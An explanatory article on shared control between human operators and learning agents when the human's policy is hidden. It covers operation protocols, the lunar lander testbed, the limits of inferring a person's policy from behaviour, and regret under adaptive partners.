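# Shared control between a human and a learning agent when the human's policy is hidden

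## What is shared control, and what does the learning agent see?

In shared control, a person and an artificial agent act on one system at the same time, and both affect what it does. For example, a driver and a lane-keeping system turn the same steering wheel. A surgeon guides a bone-milling tool on a robotic arm, and the arm resists when the tool begins to leave the planned region. Engineers call the person the operator, pilot or user, and the machine the agent, copilot or robot. In much of the recent work, the agent learns its part by trial and error, without direct access to how the person chooses actions.

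### Sharing control and trading it

The term "shared control" was used for decades without a settled meaning. In *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*, Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018) counted 348 publications using it in the IEEE engineering database for 1966 to 1999 and 2,078 for 2000 to 2016, and found that many defined it differently or not at all. They define it as a human and a robot "interacting congruently in a perception-action cycle", which means that each senses the situation, acts and senses the result, and both do so at the same time. The task must be dynamic, so that the situation keeps changing while they act, and either of them must be able to do it alone under ideal conditions.

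Several familiar arrangements are not shared control. In full teleoperation, a person drives the machine from a distance with no help from automation, while in full autonomy the machine operates without a person's input. In traded control, the person and the automation take turns. The engineers Sheridan and Verplank distinguished this from shared control in 1978, in work on undersea robots. A lane-departure alarm is not shared control either, because it never acts on the car.

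Two driver-assistance systems show the difference between trading control and sharing it. Adaptive cruise control follows the vehicle ahead until it reaches its limits, and then the driver takes over. A haptic gas pedal uses the same sensors but pushes against the driver's foot as the gap closes, so the driver and the controller work the pedal together. Abbink and colleagues describe a comparison of the two in dense traffic around Minneapolis and Saint Paul. Drivers preferred the haptic pedal, mainly because they had to keep switching the cruise control off and on.

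Later papers draw the boundary more loosely, often under the name "shared autonomy". *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (Schaff and Walter, 2020) divides shared autonomy into shared control, in which human and agent control the same physical platform, and teaming, in which they work separately towards a common goal. *Flip Co-op* (2025) also counts explicit switching of authority as shared autonomy. The driving system in *SAFe-Copilot* (Nguyen, Aasi and colleagues, 2025) falls on both sides of the boundary. It combines the driver's plan with the automatic one whenever the driver intervenes, but it also has a mode that requests human input when the automatic planner is uncertain.

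In the 2018 definition, the clause about doing the job alone fits learning agents worst. Many of them lack information that only the operator has, such as where to go, so they satisfy the definition only if "ideal circumstances" includes someone telling them.

### States, rewards and what stays out of sight

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by acting and collecting rewards. It usually describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function that assigns a number to each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state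 s. The agent looks for the policy that makes the discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, largest in expectation. A reward a hundred steps away keeps about 37 per cent of its weight when γ = 0.99, while a reward three steps away keeps less than 1 per cent when γ = 0.2.

A partially observable MDP (POMDP) models a decision-maker that cannot see the whole state. It adds to the MDP a set of observations and an observation function, which gives the probability of each observation in each state.

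Schaff and Walter explain that shared control can be an MDP or a POMDP, depending on whether the agent knows the operator's goal g. If the agent knows g, the problem is an MDP whose state includes the environment, the goal and the operator's current action. Otherwise it is a POMDP in which the agent observes only the environment and the operator's action. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (Sha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this formulation for a robot arm that helps people thread nuts and insert pegs. The agent learns without access to the environment's dynamics, the set of possible goals or the operator's policy.

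*Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) notes that earlier work uses the human's policy as the observation function, which gives the probability that a person with goal g, in state s, gives a particular input. An agent that has this policy can infer the likely goal from the person's inputs. Without it, the agent still receives the inputs but isn't told what they indicate.

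### Two state spaces in one system

Goals are not the only thing an operator may keep hidden. Avraham and Mirsky (2024), in *Shared Control with Black Box Agents using Oracle Queries*, give a more general definition that leaves open what the hidden part contains. They treat the operator as a black box, a system whose workings nobody outside can inspect, and write the shared system as

⟨S_C × S_E, A_C × A_E, T, R⟩

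where C stands for the agent (their word is "control") and E for the operator.

- S_C is the set of the agent's states, which the agent can see. S_E is the set of the operator's states, which it cannot.
- A_C and A_E are the actions open to each.
- T, the transition function, takes both current states and both chosen actions and returns the next pair of states. Avraham and Mirsky keep it deterministic but allow for chance as an extension.
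- R, the reward, depends on the joint state.

The last item makes learning difficult because the reward depends on something the agent can't observe. For example, a driver might be in the middle lane at the same steady speed on two mornings, intending to stay on the motorway on the first and to leave at the next exit on the second. The agent sees the same state both times, but holding the lane is right only on the first morning.

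The definition of the shared system does not include the operator's policy, which supplies the operator's action at each step. Even an agent with a full description of the system could therefore not tell what the operator will do next.

### Operation protocols

What T does with the two actions depends on the operation protocol, the rule that turns them into one result.

Under *restriction*, the agent can block the operator's action but cannot act in the operator's place. Avraham and Mirsky give the example of a car that guards against unsafe lane changes. The driver chooses "change" or "stay", the car chooses "allow" or "restrict", and the lane change happens only if the driver chooses "change" and the car chooses "allow".

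*Agreement* requires the agent's action to match the operator's, as when a dancing robot has to make the same next step as its partner. If the actions match, both move on; otherwise, the operator moves on and the agent stays where it is. Avraham and Mirsky's formula is slightly looser than their description, since it requires only that the agent's action be one the operator could take in the current hidden state.

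In a *weighted blend*, the system executes a = (1 − α)h + αu, where h is the operator's action, u is the agent's action, and α ranges from 0 (full human control) to 1 (full robot control). *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) uses this convention. If the driver steers 10 degrees left, the agent steers 4 degrees left and α is one half, the car steers 7 degrees left. The weight can also vary. *SAPS* (2026), which pairs a human teleoperator with a pretrained robot model, compares an even blend, outright takeover, and a blend whose weight is computed from how closely the two commands point in the same direction.

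A known weakness of blending is that the average of two sensible actions can be a bad one. If the operator means to pass an obstacle on the left and the agent on the right, the blended action drives into it. Nguyen and colleagues therefore combine plans at the level of goals ("slow down", "turn left") instead of averaging paths. Abbink and colleagues also object that when software mixes steering commands downstream of the steering wheel, the driver can't tell how much the controller is contributing without added feedback, whereas a motor that pushes on the wheel lets the driver feel that contribution directly.

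With *additive correction*, the agent adds its own action to the operator's, a = h + u. For instance, when an operator lowers a peg slightly off-centre, the agent adds a small sideways shift. In the tasks of Sha and colleagues, the parts fit with less than a millimetre to spare, which is roughly the precision at which a person working through a remote interface needs help. The operator has full control when u is zero, but u can also cancel h entirely. Schaff and Walter note that an agent trained only to avoid collisions could succeed by holding the vehicle still. They therefore train the agent to keep its corrections as small as the safety requirement permits.

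In *advice and authorisation*, one party proposes an action and the other evaluates it before anything is carried out. Advice alone would count as decision support under the 2018 definition, but *From Proposal to Execution* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) brings it into one framework with the other modes. The evaluation rule depends on the interaction context, meaning the current level of autonomy and the operator's attention. In the advisory case, the robot might suggest a route, and the human either follows it or does something else. In the authorisation case, the robot asks first and carries out the action itself if the human approves; if the human refuses, control passes to them. Teleoperation and full autonomy are special cases in which the chosen action is carried out directly. If the operator's attention is too low for any evaluation, a recovery policy takes over.

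A worked example shows how much advice can help. A human and a robot face three bridges, each with an immediate payoff and a chance of a later one.

| Bridge | Immediate payoff if the human crosses | Immediate payoff if the robot crosses | Later payoff | Chance of the later payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 15 | 15 | 10 | 0.8 |
| B2 | −15 | −40 | 150 | 0.99 |
| B3 | −15 | 20 | 112 | 0.9 |

The human is short-sighted (γ = 0.2) and the robot is far-sighted (γ = 0.99). Alone, the human takes B1, worth 15 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 10 = 16.6, and the robot takes B3, worth 20 + 0.99 × 0.9 × 112, or about 120. Neither picks B2, which is worth 14.7 to the human, who heavily discounts the later reward, and 107 to the robot, which incurs a larger penalty for crossing. But if the robot advises B2 and the human accepts, the human crosses with the smaller penalty, and the result is worth about 132 at γ = 0.99.

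If the human accepts advice with probability ρ, the advice is therefore worth 132ρ + 16.6(1 − ρ), or about 126 when ρ is 0.95 and 40 when ρ is 0.2. Advice beats full autonomy only when ρ exceeds roughly 0.90. The formula uses the robot's long horizon for accepted advice and the human's short one for refused advice, but this inconsistency has little effect on the threshold, which only falls to about 0.89 with γ = 0.99 throughout.

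So the case for advising depends on ρ, which belongs to the operator's side of the system. Shekhar and colleagues assume its values, picking them for the bridge example and generating them with a formula for one-step lookahead in the grid-world simulations. No people took part. An agent working with a real operator has to start without knowing ρ.

### The lunar lander

Lunar Lander, a small video game from the OpenAI Gym collection of test problems, recurs across this literature. The player has to land a spacecraft gently. Reddy and colleagues turned the game into a test of shared control by hiding the landing site from the agent. The program picks the site's horizontal position at random at the start of every episode. The human sees two flags marking the site on the screen, but the agent's state does not include them.

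The operator has six possible inputs: steer left, right or neither, each with the main engine on or off. The game runs at 50 frames a second for at most 1,000 steps, so a flight lasts 20 seconds or less. It ends early if the craft crashes, leaves the screen or comes to rest. The agent receives the operator's input and issues the command to the engines. It picks the action closest to the operator's from those it rates highly enough. This method is similar to additive correction, but it works for actions that can't be added together.

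In the version with the fewest assumptions, which Reddy and colleagues use for most of their experiments, the division looks like this:

| Item | Does the agent see it? |
|---|---|
| The craft's position, velocity, angle, angular velocity and leg contacts | Yes, as eight numbers at every step |
| The operator's current input | Yes, appended to those eight numbers |
| Penalties for speed and tilt | Yes, at every step |
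| Success at the intended site, or a crash | Only when the episode ends |
| The landing site | No |
| The physics of the craft | No, only its effects |
| The operator's policy | No, only the actions it produces |

During the flight, the operator's input is both a command and the agent's only clue to where the flags are. Earlier inputs also contain clues, but Reddy and colleagues found that an agent that responded only to the present moment worked better on their tasks than one with a memory.

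The game comes in several versions, and the differences matter when comparing results. *FlashBack* (2025) keeps the hidden landing pad but replaces the six inputs with continuous thrust on two engines. Avraham and Mirsky use the same game without a hidden landing pad. The operator fires the engines, the agent decides only whether to supply fuel, and both see the same state. Their agreement systems are much harder for the learner, which sees its own state and whether its last action succeeded, but has to choose without first seeing the operator's move.

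## What is hidden about the human's policy, and why can watching not reveal all of it?

When researchers call the operator's policy hidden, they can mean several different things. Take a driver who is about to change lanes in a car that also steers. The assistance system may lack any of the following:

- the mapping from situations to actions, such as how small a gap in traffic the driver accepts
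- the private goal, such as leaving at the next exit
- memory and attention, such as whether the driver noticed a motorcycle in the mirror ten seconds ago
- beliefs about how the machine works, such as expecting it to brake for the car in front when it won't
- skill and the pattern of errors, such as turning the wheel too far in a crosswind
- the way the driver would respond to a different agent, for instance one that pushed harder on the wheel

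These are easy to confuse because the agent sees only behaviour. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, point out that an agent has to tell mistakes from intentional deviations. A driver who drifts towards the verge may be making room for a lorry or looking at a phone, and the agent should correct the driver only in the second case.

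We can write the operator's policy as π(a | s, g, m, b), where the action a depends on the situation s as the operator perceives it, the goal g, memory and attention m, and beliefs b about the agent. π also reflects the operator's skill and errors, since a clumsy operator sometimes picks actions that do not serve g. The agent usually records only a and part of s.

### Why nobody can read the policy off, or simply ask for it

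An engineer can run a program's policy on any situation to see what it does, but can't do this with a person's policy because it isn't stored in a file. Asking the operator to describe the policy works badly for skilled movement.

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports on three experts whom researchers filmed teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency opening of the airway through the front of the neck. The researchers compared the lessons with a reference list of steps, for which they had recruited three more surgeons. Although the experts were trying to pass on what they knew, on average they left out 71 per cent of the knowledge steps, 51 per cent of the action steps and 73 per cent of the decision steps. They explained how to carry out an action only 13 per cent of the time. In later interviews they described 44 per cent of the steps unprompted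 and 66 per cent with prompting, so they could put into words some of what they had left out. The sample was small, with only three experts and one procedure.

Expert typists also perform far better than their explicit knowledge of key locations would suggest, according to *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks*. In *Chord skill*, participants practised pressing several keys at once, and afterwards 20 of 32 knew exactly which combinations they had practised. But those who knew more were not faster, and participants said they often had to reconstruct the combinations to write them down. So even a correct report may not describe the process that controls the fingers.

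Drivers may also misunderstand how they change lanes. A driver turns the wheel towards the new lane, then turns it the other way to straighten the car. *Sensorimotor Basis of Motor Vehicle Control* (Xu, 2016) reviews simulator studies in which drivers who couldn't see the road left out the second turn, and the simulated car ran off the road. One explanation is that drivers imagine the car gliding sideways without changing its heading. In Xu's own test in a real car, however, drivers changed lanes accurately without vision, apparently by using the forces they felt, which an account of steering based only on what the driver sees would leave out.

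Reports are much better for deliberate choices. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, gave people 100 choices between pairs of rental homes or films, each described by nine attributes, and then asked how much weight they had put on each attribute. The researchers compared the answers with weights that a computational model inferred from the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. About half the participants in the home studies used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. People also described their own choices more accurately than paid observers who had seen every one of them. (The information was in the choices, since the model found it there. The observers were just worse at getting it out.)

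An agent can therefore reasonably ask a driver where they are going or whether they prefer speed to comfort, but it should not expect a usable account of how they steer.

### Three grades of access

If the operator can't describe the policy, the agent has to learn about it by watching, and what it can observe differs between systems.

At best, the agent sees the operator's inputs, as in Reddy and colleagues' lunar lander game, so it gets one direct sample of the policy at each step.

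Some agents see only how the shared system moved. Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan (2026), in *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation*, describe such a system as

ẋ = f(x) + g_h(x)u_h + g_r(x)u_r

Here x is the system's state and ẋ is its rate of change. The term f describes what the system does on its own, u_h and u_r are the human's and the robot's inputs, and the two g terms give the effect of each input. If everything on the right except u_h is known, the robot can subtract the other terms from the measured motion to find the human's contribution. Ascencio Trejo and colleagues do something similar in simulation. Their robot predicts the next movement under each of several candidate human policies and shifts probability towards the candidates whose predictions fit best.

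Movement is weaker evidence of the human's policy than the human's inputs. If the robot's model of the system leaves out the wind, a gust looks like steering. The agent's own action can also hide the human's choice. Under the restriction protocol, when the agent blocks a lane change, the car stays in its lane whether the driver chose "change" or "stay", so the agent can't tell which the driver wanted.

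With the least access, the agent learns only whether a joint action succeeded. *Synthesizing Control for a System with Black Box Environment*, by Iosti, Peled and colleagues, studies a controller that cannot see the other side's current state and has to work from a limited view of the history. Under the agreement protocol, a success identifies the operator's action, while a failure rules out one option. A failure therefore reveals the operator's action if there are two options, but leaves five possibilities if there are six.

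### Situations that never came up

Watching has limits even with better access. The simplest is coverage, since the agent sees what the operator does only in situations that occur.

Suppose a task has ten situations. The operator has six possible inputs, as in the lunar lander, and always chooses the same one in a given situation. If the record covers only seven of the situations, any input is possible in the other three, so 6³ = 216 different policies fit the record perfectly. A thousand more recordings of the same seven situations would not rule out any of them.

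Situations that occur rarely are less of a problem, but they take longer to learn about. Even if an operator has done the same thing on all 30 visits to a situation, there could still be a 10 per cent chance of a different action on the next visit. An operator with a 10 per cent chance of deviating on each visit would still take the usual action 30 times in a row about 4 per cent of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04).

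In shared control, the agent helps determine which situations occur. A lane-keeping system that works well keeps the car near the middle of the lane, so it rarely observes how the driver recovers from a skid. If it fails, it will be working with a part of the driver's policy that it has never observed. Similarly, Xu's results suggest that drivers in a simulator lack forces they use on the road, so an agent trained there would be learning about a driver in a different situation.

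Avraham and Mirsky built a small test system, the "combination lock", in which poor coverage severely hurts performance. The agent has to find a particular sequence of actions, and one tempting wrong step leads into a "sink" state where nearly everything fails. A learner without outside help failed about 98 per cent of the time, the same rate as runs that ended in the sink. Choosing actions at random failed less often, 87 per cent of the time, probably because the learner settled on the wrong step early and never saw what came after the right one.

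### Situations that look alike

Two situations can look the same to the agent and different to the operator, which is called aliasing. The driver in the middle lane who sometimes leaves at the next exit is an example. If h stands for everything the agent cannot see and o for what it can, then watching the driver teaches the agent

P(a | o) = Σ_h P(h | o) π(a | o, h)

which is the driver's policy averaged over the hidden part. Say the driver takes the exit on one morning in five. After 10,000 mornings, the agent will have a very accurate estimate of 20 per cent, but the driver is never 20 per cent leaving. On any given morning the driver either intends to take the exit or doesn't. An agent that always prepares for "stay" is right 80 per cent of the time, and further recordings of the same kind will not improve on that.

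The agent can tell the two cases apart with a new observation, such as the indicator, the address in the navigation system, or the day of the week if the driver visits a parent on Fridays. Sometimes the agent already has the clue and only needs to remember it, for example if the driver slowed down a minute ago to read a sign. Attention is harder to infer this way. A driver who has seen the motorcycle and one who hasn't may hold the wheel identically until one pulls out, so the agent would need a camera on the driver's eyes, and even that shows only where the driver looked.

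### Different explanations for the same behaviour

A wheelchair user who always passes a certain table on the left could have any of three reasons, all of which would produce the same path. The reason could be a goal, if they like the view from the window on that side. It could be skill, if a weak right hand makes right turns difficult. Or it could be a belief about the machine, if the chair once hit something on the right and they now think its sensors miss obstacles there.

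As long as nothing changes, the agent can manage without knowing which is true. It expects a left turn and gets one. The explanations come apart when someone changes the chair. A more sensitive joystick would matter to the user with the weak hand, and a display of what the sensors detect would matter to the one who distrusts them, but neither would affect the one who likes the view. More recordings with the old chair cannot settle the question. (Goals have this problem in an especially stubborn form, because many different goals can make the same behaviour sensible.)

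The candidate policies of Ascencio Trejo and colleagues differ in this kind of belief. The simplest simulated human plans as if the robot contributed nothing. The robot works out its best response to that human, the next candidate human responds to that robot, and so on. When the robot hardly acts, these candidates are probably hard to tell apart. Ascencio Trejo and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot identify behaviour outside the set of candidates. The probabilities assigned to the candidates add up to one even if every candidate is wrong, so a confident estimate may mean only that the other candidates fit worse.

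### The coin example

Some choices can't be predicted even by an agent that knows the policy perfectly. Suppose that in every round the operator secretly tosses a fair coin and moves left on heads and right on tails. The agent has to choose left or right at the same moment, and the round succeeds if the two moves match. If the agent chooses left with probability q, its chance of success is

q × ½ + (1 − q) × ½ = ½

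whatever q is. The agent may base q on every earlier round, using any learning method and any amount of memory, and the result is the same because the new toss has nothing to do with the old ones. Luck will typically move the score by about five percentage points over 100 rounds, but by only half a point over 10,000.

With two options, the agent can work out every past toss from its successes and failures. After a few thousand rounds it will know the operator's whole policy, which is to go left half the time, but it will still succeed in only half the rounds.

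If the agent can ask "Heads or tails?" after the toss and before the move, and the operator answers truthfully, the agent succeeds every time it asks. Each answer helps only in its own round, so an agent that asks in half the rounds succeeds in 75 per cent of all rounds. Answers that come after the move don't help, and neither do answers collected during training, however many there are. The agent would do just as well if it saw the operator's move before making its own, so the order of moves matters too.

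The agent can succeed more often if the coin is biased. If the operator goes left 80 per cent of the time, the agent's best strategy is always to go left, which succeeds in 80 per cent of rounds. Choosing left at random 80 per cent of the time, as the operator does, succeeds in only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent. In general, if an agent has to move without further clues, its success rate in a given situation cannot exceed the probability of the operator's most likely action.

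Avraham and Mirsky built a similar case into a test system called "Cases", in which the black box picks a branch at random and the agent must later choose the path that matches it. They observe that in this system queries during learning cannot help during execution, but a query at the time of action can reveal the branch. However, their measurements do not show the expected ceiling. The learner without queries failed less than 1 per cent of the time on this system, which is hard to reconcile with their description of it. The argument for the ceiling therefore depends on the arithmetic.

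What looks like chance in a person's actions may come from a tremor, a glance away or a passing thought. If the cause leaves no trace in what the agent observes, the agent faces the same limit on prediction as with a coin toss. But a new sensor might pick up a tremor ahead of time, which is impossible for a toss that hasn't happened yet.

### What more data can cure

When part of the human's policy is hidden because the agent has seen too little of something that keeps happening, more data of the same kind will reveal it. To uncover the rest, the agent needs different data, or information at the moment of action.

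| What is hidden | What more recordings of the same kind provide | What they leave hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping from situations to actions | Accurate frequencies in situations that recur | Behaviour in situations that never occur |
| Private goal | How often the operator's usual behaviour changes | Today's goal, until something gives it away |
| Memory and attention | Average behaviour across attentive and inattentive moments | What the operator has noticed right now |
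| Beliefs about the machine | The behaviour that those beliefs produce with the present agent | The beliefs themselves, if others would produce the same behaviour |
| Skill and errors | The size and frequency of habitual errors, if the goal is known | Whether a particular odd action is an error |
| Response to a different agent | Very little | Nearly all of it, until the agent varies its own behaviour |

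More observation can reveal some of what is hidden, but only if the operator stays the same while the agent collects its data. Ascencio Trejo and colleagues allow the human's policy to change over time, so their robot gives older evidence less weight. This lets it follow an operator who is learning or getting tired, but its estimate always rests mainly on recent behaviour, however long the record is.

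## How does learning with a human differ from single-agent reinforcement learning?

Learning with a human operator can be mathematically identical to learning alone if the operator follows a fixed policy that depends only on the state and the agent can see that state. The agent can then treat the operator as part of the environment, like wind or friction, and use ordinary reinforcement learning.

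### The operator as part of the environment

Let s be the visible state, h the operator's current input and a the agent's action, and suppose the agent sees both s and h before it acts. Treat the pair (s, h) as one extended state. After the agent acts, the system moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, h, a). The operator then looks at s′ and chooses a new input h′ with probability π_h(h′ | s′). The probability of both is the product

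P((s′, h′) | (s, h), a) = T(s′ | s, h, a) × π_h(h′ | s′)

In general, the second factor could depend on the whole history, but this operator looks only at s′. The right-hand side therefore depends on nothing earlier than the current extended state, as the Markov property requires. If the reward also depends only on s, h and a, the problem is an ordinary MDP.

The agent never needs to know π_h. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate Q of the future reward for each action in each state. After every step it moves the estimate for the action just taken towards

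r + γ max Q((s′, h′), a′)

where r is the reward just received and the maximum is over the agent's possible next actions a′. The operator's policy does not appear in this expression. The operator simply acts, and the resulting h′ is a sample from π_h. In a finite MDP, Q-learning converges to the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and shrinks its learning steps at a suitable rate.

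The operator can be clumsy or random, as long as the randomness follows the same pattern throughout, and can even react to what the agent just did. For example, a driver who brakes whenever the car beeps still fits the MDP, because the beep is part of the previous step. If the agent has to act before it sees the operator's input h, it can average over the possible inputs and still have an MDP, although it may do worse, as in the coin example.

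Abu-Khalaf, Karaman and Rus (2019), in *Shared Linear Quadratic Regulation Control*, work out a case of this kind and apply it to following another car. The person's correction is a fixed multiple of the error, and the agent adds a correction of its own. Say the error x would grow at the rate x if nobody acted, and the driver applies −3x. With the agent's correction u, the error changes at the rate

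x − 3x + u = −2x + u

The agent would face the same system if the error grew at 2x and the driver applied −4x. It needs only the sum of the two terms to choose the best correction, and it can learn that sum from how the system responds. The method assumes that the person's rule is linear and keeps the system stable, that the agent can measure the person's input and the full state, and that it knows how inputs affect the system.

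The policy the agent learns this way works only with that person present. If the cost function weights squared error and the agent's squared effort equally, the best correction in this example is about −0.24x. If the driver let go, the error would grow at a rate of 0.76x with only this correction. Abu-Khalaf and colleagues therefore treat taking over from the person as a separate problem.

### Private goals and memory

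A private goal breaks the reduction because the operator's next input then depends on something outside the extended state. Take again the driver who leaves at the next exit on one morning in five. As the exit approaches, the car drifts right in 60 per cent of seconds if the driver means to leave and in 10 per cent otherwise. The agent sees a drift now. The chance of another one in the next second depends on what happened a second ago:

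| A second ago | Now | Chance that the driver is leaving | Chance of a drift in the next second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Drift | 90% | 55% |
| No drift | Drift | 40% | 30% |

Both rows have the same current state and input but different futures, so the process is not Markov. The best policy may therefore need to depend on more than the current state, and Q-learning is no longer guaranteed to find an optimal policy.

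An agent that knew how drivers behave under each goal could fix this by adding the probabilities in the third column to its state, which would make the problem an MDP again. But computing those probabilities requires π_h, which is hidden. The agent could instead base its actions on the whole history, but the number of histories grows quickly. With six possible inputs, ten steps allow about 60 million input sequences.

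An operator's memory causes the same difficulty. This difficulty is easier to fix if the operator responds only to the last few visible events, because the agent can add those events to its state.

### Rewards that only the person can give

Reddy and colleagues split the reward into two parts:

R = R_general + R_feedback

The agent has access to the part of the reward that covers things like avoiding crashes. The other part depends on the person's private goal, and the agent receives its value only when the person reports it, for instance by pressing a button.

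This limits planning and practice in simulation. A single agent with a good model of its environment can predict an outcome and calculate its reward. In the lunar lander game, a million simulated flights could teach the agent how to avoid crashes but not where to land.

Even when the person gives feedback, its meaning may be unclear. If a driver says "no" after an automatic lane change, the gap may have been too small, the car may have chosen the wrong exit, or the driver may not want it to change lanes on its own. A learner that just subtracts a point from its last action's score handles only the first case properly. Mirsky and colleagues warn against treating such signals as interchangeable.

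### Trials that take human time

The convergence theorem for Q-learning puts no limit on the number of trials. In software, more trials mostly require more computation, but each trial with a human operator takes that person's time. At the lunar lander game's 50 frames a second, a million steps would take more than five and a half hours of flying.

Random exploration is also a problem. A learner usually tries unfamiliar actions to find out what they do, but in a car an unfamiliar action can injure someone. It can also spoil the data. Reddy and colleagues point out that people rely on seeing the effects of their own inputs, so they give worse inputs when an agent keeps overriding them. For a similar reason, Abu-Khalaf and colleagues have the agent learn from several separate movements of the system instead of continuously adding random noise to the controls. Their linear model needs little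 data. A system with n state variables has n(n + 1)/2 coefficients to estimate, so three measurements can be enough when n = 2.

### Operators who learn

An environment is non-stationary if its rules change over time. A human operator who is still learning makes the agent's environment non-stationary even when the physics stays the same, because π_h in the product above then changes with time. Q-learning's convergence guarantee no longer applies, because it requires a single set of transition probabilities.

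Old data also become misleading when the operator's policy changes. Suppose an operator's error rate is 30 per cent for the first 200 flights and 10 per cent for the next 200. The average over all 400 is 20 per cent, which describes neither period. An agent that uses only the last 50 flights gets an estimate centred on 10 per cent, but with a standard error of about four percentage points. Experience replay, in which an agent stores past steps and trains on them repeatedly, is also vulnerable to old data, since many of the stored inputs may come from a policy the operator no longer follows.

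In *Learning to Collaborate in Markov Decision Processes*, Radanovic, Devidze and colleagues (2019) ask how slowly a partner, such as a driver getting used to an autopilot, must change for the agent to be able to learn. They measure performance by regret, the total reward the agent loses over T episodes compared with the best single policy. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per episode shrinks to zero.

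"Learning to Collaborate in Markov Decision Processes" assumes that the partner's policy changes by at most about T^(−α) between episodes, where T is the number of episodes. The regret of its algorithms then grows no faster than T^max(1 − 3α/7, 1/4). Over 10,000 episodes, ignoring constant factors, the average regret per episode is about 0.02 when α = 1 and 0.14 when α = ½. When α = 0, the partner's policy may change by a fixed amount every time, and keeping regret below linear growth is computationally hard if the learning parity with noise problem is hard.

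One algorithm copes with change by restarting at regular intervals. The other averages over recent periods of different lengths, because a person might react badly to an agent that suddenly behaves differently. Both require the agent to know the rules of the task and to see the partner's whole policy at the end of each episode. An agent in shared control usually sees only some of the actions, so its problem is much harder.

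### Dividing the credit

A learning operator also makes it harder to tell whose actions caused an improvement. Suppose an agent changes its policy after a week and the success rate rises from 60 to 70 per cent. If the operator would have reached 70 per cent through practice alone, the agent's change did nothing, but a before-and-after comparison would attribute the ten-point gain to it.

If the operator's policy is fixed, the agent can use enough data to separate its own effect on the outcome from the operator's. The operator responds to the same situation in the same way on average, so a lasting difference in results between two agent actions must come from the agent. Detecting that difference can take many trials. If one action leads to success 50 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent, the agent needs about 200 flights with each before the difference reaches two standard errors.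 Delayed effects make the problem harder. Avraham and Mirsky note that the harm from an action may appear only several steps later, and by then the operator has also acted several times.

Mixing the two agent policies at random, instead of testing one after the other, would separate the agent's effect from the effect of the operator's practice. But this works only if the operator's behaviour doesn't depend on the mixture.

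### The lane-change example

In the earlier car example, a guard can block unsafe lane changes. Whenever the next lane is occupied, blocking carries a penalty of 5 for the nuisance of a stiff wheel, whether or not the driver tries to change lanes. Allowing carries no penalty if the driver stays in lane and a penalty of 100 if the driver tries to change lanes.

Drivers protected by the guard have become a little careless and attempt the change 10 per cent of the time. Without the guard, they would look more carefully and attempt it only 4 per cent of the time.

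| What the driver is used to | Attempts | Average cost of blocking | Average cost of allowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guard always blocks | 10% | 5 | 10 |
| The guard never blocks | 4% | 5 | 4 |

An agent that starts with the guard on collects data only for the first row. It calculates that allowing would cost 0.10 × 100 = 10, which is more than the cost of 5 for blocking, so it keeps blocking. But if it stopped blocking for good, drivers would move to the second row and the cost of allowing would fall to 4. Over 1,000 such situations, blocking costs 5,000, while allowing would cost 4,000. Further data make the agent more certain of the 10 per cent figure, so it never corrects the mistake.

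This is a failure of off-policy evaluation, which uses data collected under one policy to judge another. The method assumes that the environment responds the same way under both policies, but here the driver responds differently. The agent could in principle add the driver's reliance on the guard to the state, but it can't see that reliance, so the problem is again a POMDP.

Occasional exploration doesn't help either. Imagine that the guard blocks a fraction q of the time at random, and that the attempt rate rises in a straight line from 4 per cent at q = 0 to 10 per cent at q = 1. The average cost is then

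5q + (1 − q)(4 + 6q) = 4 + 7q − 6q²

When the guard always blocks (q = 1), the cost is 5. When it blocks 90 per cent of the time, the cost rises to 5.44, because drivers are still nearly as careless and now sometimes get through. An agent that makes small changes and keeps those that help would therefore return to blocking every time. The cost falls below 5 only when the guard blocks less than one time in six.

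The agent would have to switch the guard off and leave it off until drivers adjusted. It would then need about 1,500 situations to show that the attempt rate was two standard errors below the break-even level of 5 per cent. Roughly 60 of those situations would involve an attempt to move into an occupied lane, so nobody should run this experiment on a public road.

### Two kinds of regret

The example also shows why external regret, the usual measure of learning, can miss the problem. It compares the agent's results with those of the best fixed policy, assuming the partner would have acted exactly as recorded. Since the recorded drivers attempt the change 10 per cent of the time, blocking is the best fixed policy and the agent's external regret is zero. Policy regret instead compares the agent's results with those of the best fixed policy when the partner responds to that policy. By this measure,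 the agent's regret is 1 every time.

The two measures can also conflict. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) proves that in some settings where rewards depend on recent actions, every sequence of actions that keeps either kind of regret low makes the other grow in proportion to time.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect in every round. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which two players who both keep external regret low end up defecting and get 0.2 each per round. If both play tit-for-tat, starting with cooperation and then copying the other's previous move, they get 0.6 each per round, but their external regret grows linearly.

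Radanovic and colleagues prove a guarantee about external regret. They acknowledge that this guarantee becomes less useful when the partner adapts to the agent, and they add a condition limiting how much harm the partner's choices can do. Under that condition, if regret is low, the joint reward is still within a constant factor of the best possible.

### What theory proves about adaptive partners

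Most of the theoretical work calls the partner an "adversary", but the term includes any partner the agent doesn't control, even a helpful one. In *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024) study how policy regret grows when the partner chooses a policy in each episode in response to the agent's policies so far. Here S is the number of states, A the number of agent actions and H the number of steps in an episode.

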